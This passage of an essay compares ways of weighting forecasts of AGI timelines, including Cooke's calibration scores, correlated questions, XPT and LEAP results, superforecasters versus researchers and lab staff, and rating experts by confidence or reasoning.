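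Calleo tested how much this matters in simulations, where the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies on subjects such as political violence and oil markets, he estimated that 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. His conclusions about individual experts, however, depended on how he modelled the links between questions. By his formula, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a very large set carries no more information than about 15 independent questions.

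If Farah and Greg's ten AI questions are worth only five independent ones, $T$ halves for both forecasters. Farah's calibration score rises to 0.79 and Greg's to 0.30. Greg's share of the weight rises from 18% to 43%, and the combined chance of AGI by 2035 falls from 43% to 33%, close to the 30% that equal weights give. When there is little independent evidence about who is better, careful performance weighting gives a result close to ordinary averaging.

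Even a long record of accurate forecasts might not carry over to AGI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe forecasting in that field as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", and forecasts of AGI dates have the same two problems. The XPT compared participants' accuracy on resolved questions with the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not differ consistently in outlook from the least accurate quarter. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy so far gives little evidence about whose long-term risk estimates to believe.

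That result is often relevant to arguments about AI, but it isn't about timing. A forecaster's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 depends on how likely she thinks sufficiently powerful AI is to arrive by then and how dangerous she thinks it would be. If two people both give arrival a 90% chance, but one thinks such AI has a 20% chance of causing catastrophe and the other thinks 1%, they will put the risk at 18% and 0.9%. Two people could also agree on the risk while one expects AGI in 2035 and the other in 2065. Accurate forecasters might therefore agree about dates and still differ about risk. The resolved questions covered bioweapons and hydrogen as well as AI, so they weren't chosen to test knowledge of AI progress.

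Over one year, the AI Digest survey found no clear difference in accuracy between people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) early and those who expected it late. So there is no evidence that weighting AGI forecasts by performance would favour either early or late dates.

### Superforecasters, researchers and laboratory staff

When individual forecasters lack reliable scores, people often choose a group to trust instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which announced the XPT's results, described experts and superforecasters as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity’s future".

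In general, the case for giving weight to superforecasters is stronger than the case for experts, and few superforecasters have careers that depend on AI. In LEAP, they also spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, about twice as long as the experts. But their record is mostly in geopolitics, and in the XPT they underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did.

Domain experts are more likely to know what current systems can do and which methods look promising. That knowledge probably helps most with forecasts a year or two ahead. But it gave them no overall advantage on the resolved XPT questions, and machine-learning researchers did badly in 2022 at predicting which tasks AI would do first.

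Experts can build a model of what AGI requires and forecasters can estimate the quantities that go into it, so the two kinds of knowledge don't have to be weighted against each other. Hadshar gives an example based on a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power transformative AI would need. With some of the XPT superforecasters' estimates as inputs, the model gave a 3% chance that enough computing power would be attainable by 2030. The result is only as good as the model, but critics can see which parts came from the experts and which from the forecasters.

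Laboratory staff are the forecasters most likely to have inside information, but they also have the clearest commercial interest in predicting early dates for AGI. LEAP provides little evidence yet about how accurate they are, because only 20 of its 76 industry respondents worked at one of five leading companies. Their knowledge of unreleased models is a good reason to give their forecasts extra weight on what AI will do in the next year. It is a weaker reason to trust their forecasts about problems that their next model won't solve, and they have the same commercial interest there.

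The choice between researchers' and superforecasters' forecasts currently makes little difference. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups' median AGI dates were only three years apart, so any weighted average of them falls within those three years. Equal weights are a reasonable default, since neither group has shown greater accuracy at this kind of forecast. The weight given to the heads of AI companies matters more, because their dates are about twenty years earlier. So far, they have no public record of scored forecasts that would justify giving them most of the weight.

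### Confidence, reputation and good reasons

Experts' ratings of their own expertise are easy to collect, but people's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Among the 72 experts in the World Health Organization study, those who gave narrower ranges tended to be less well calibrated, with a rank correlation of −0.40. Aspinall and colleagues warn that weighting people by their own confidence therefore tends to produce inaccurate combined estimates. The link between narrow ranges and poor calibration was weaker among the better-calibrated experts, so confidence isn't always a bad sign. A study of sea-level rise asked its experts to rate themselves, but *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”* explains that the analysts left those ratings out and used Cooke's scores instead.

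Experts could rate one another instead. Citation counts already do something like this, and people invited to LEAP could recommend others, which led to 172 more invitations. Colleagues can probably tell who understands a technical subject, but they have seldom seen each other's forecasts scored. If most experts in a field favour one approach, they may also undervalue the people who see its limits. The XPT's reward for predicting other participants' long-term forecasts has a similar drawback: it encourages careful thought about what informed people believe, but it doesn't reward someone for being right when everyone else is wrong.

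Judging the reasons experts give seems closer to rewarding knowledge. LEAP does some of this by awarding prizes for the best rationales, and the organisers keep the criteria secret so that panelists can't tailor their answers to them. They don't use the judges' scores to weight the forecasts. Doing so would favour people who write well and at length, and 47% of superforecasters' rationales ran to more than 100 words, compared with 25% of experts'. A forecast can also be accurate when the reasoning behind it is poor. Steinhardt's total for the MATH test was nearly right, although much of his reasoning was wrong. Once enough of LEAP's questions have resolved, the institute could check whether the panelists with the best rationales also made the best forecasts.

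None of these methods directly rewards knowledge of open problems. Cooke's model comes closest, but it gives more weight to experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow, and someone who only extends trend lines can score well for years. For the weights to reflect knowledge of open problems, the test questions would have to be ones on which a specialist disagrees with the trend line. Suppose that scores on a test of long-term memory have been rising steadily and the trend points to 60% by the end of 2028. A specialist who knows that the gains came from a technique that can yield little more might give a range of 35% to 45%. If the result is 41%, the model shifts weight to her from the person who followed the trend, because of something she knew about the problem.

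Her one correct forecast might have been luck, so the organisers would need many such questions, about problems different enough that a single new model couldn't settle them all. They would also need to include questions where the specialists expect a problem to be solved sooner than the trend suggests. Otherwise, pessimists would score well in years of slow progress, regardless of what they knew.
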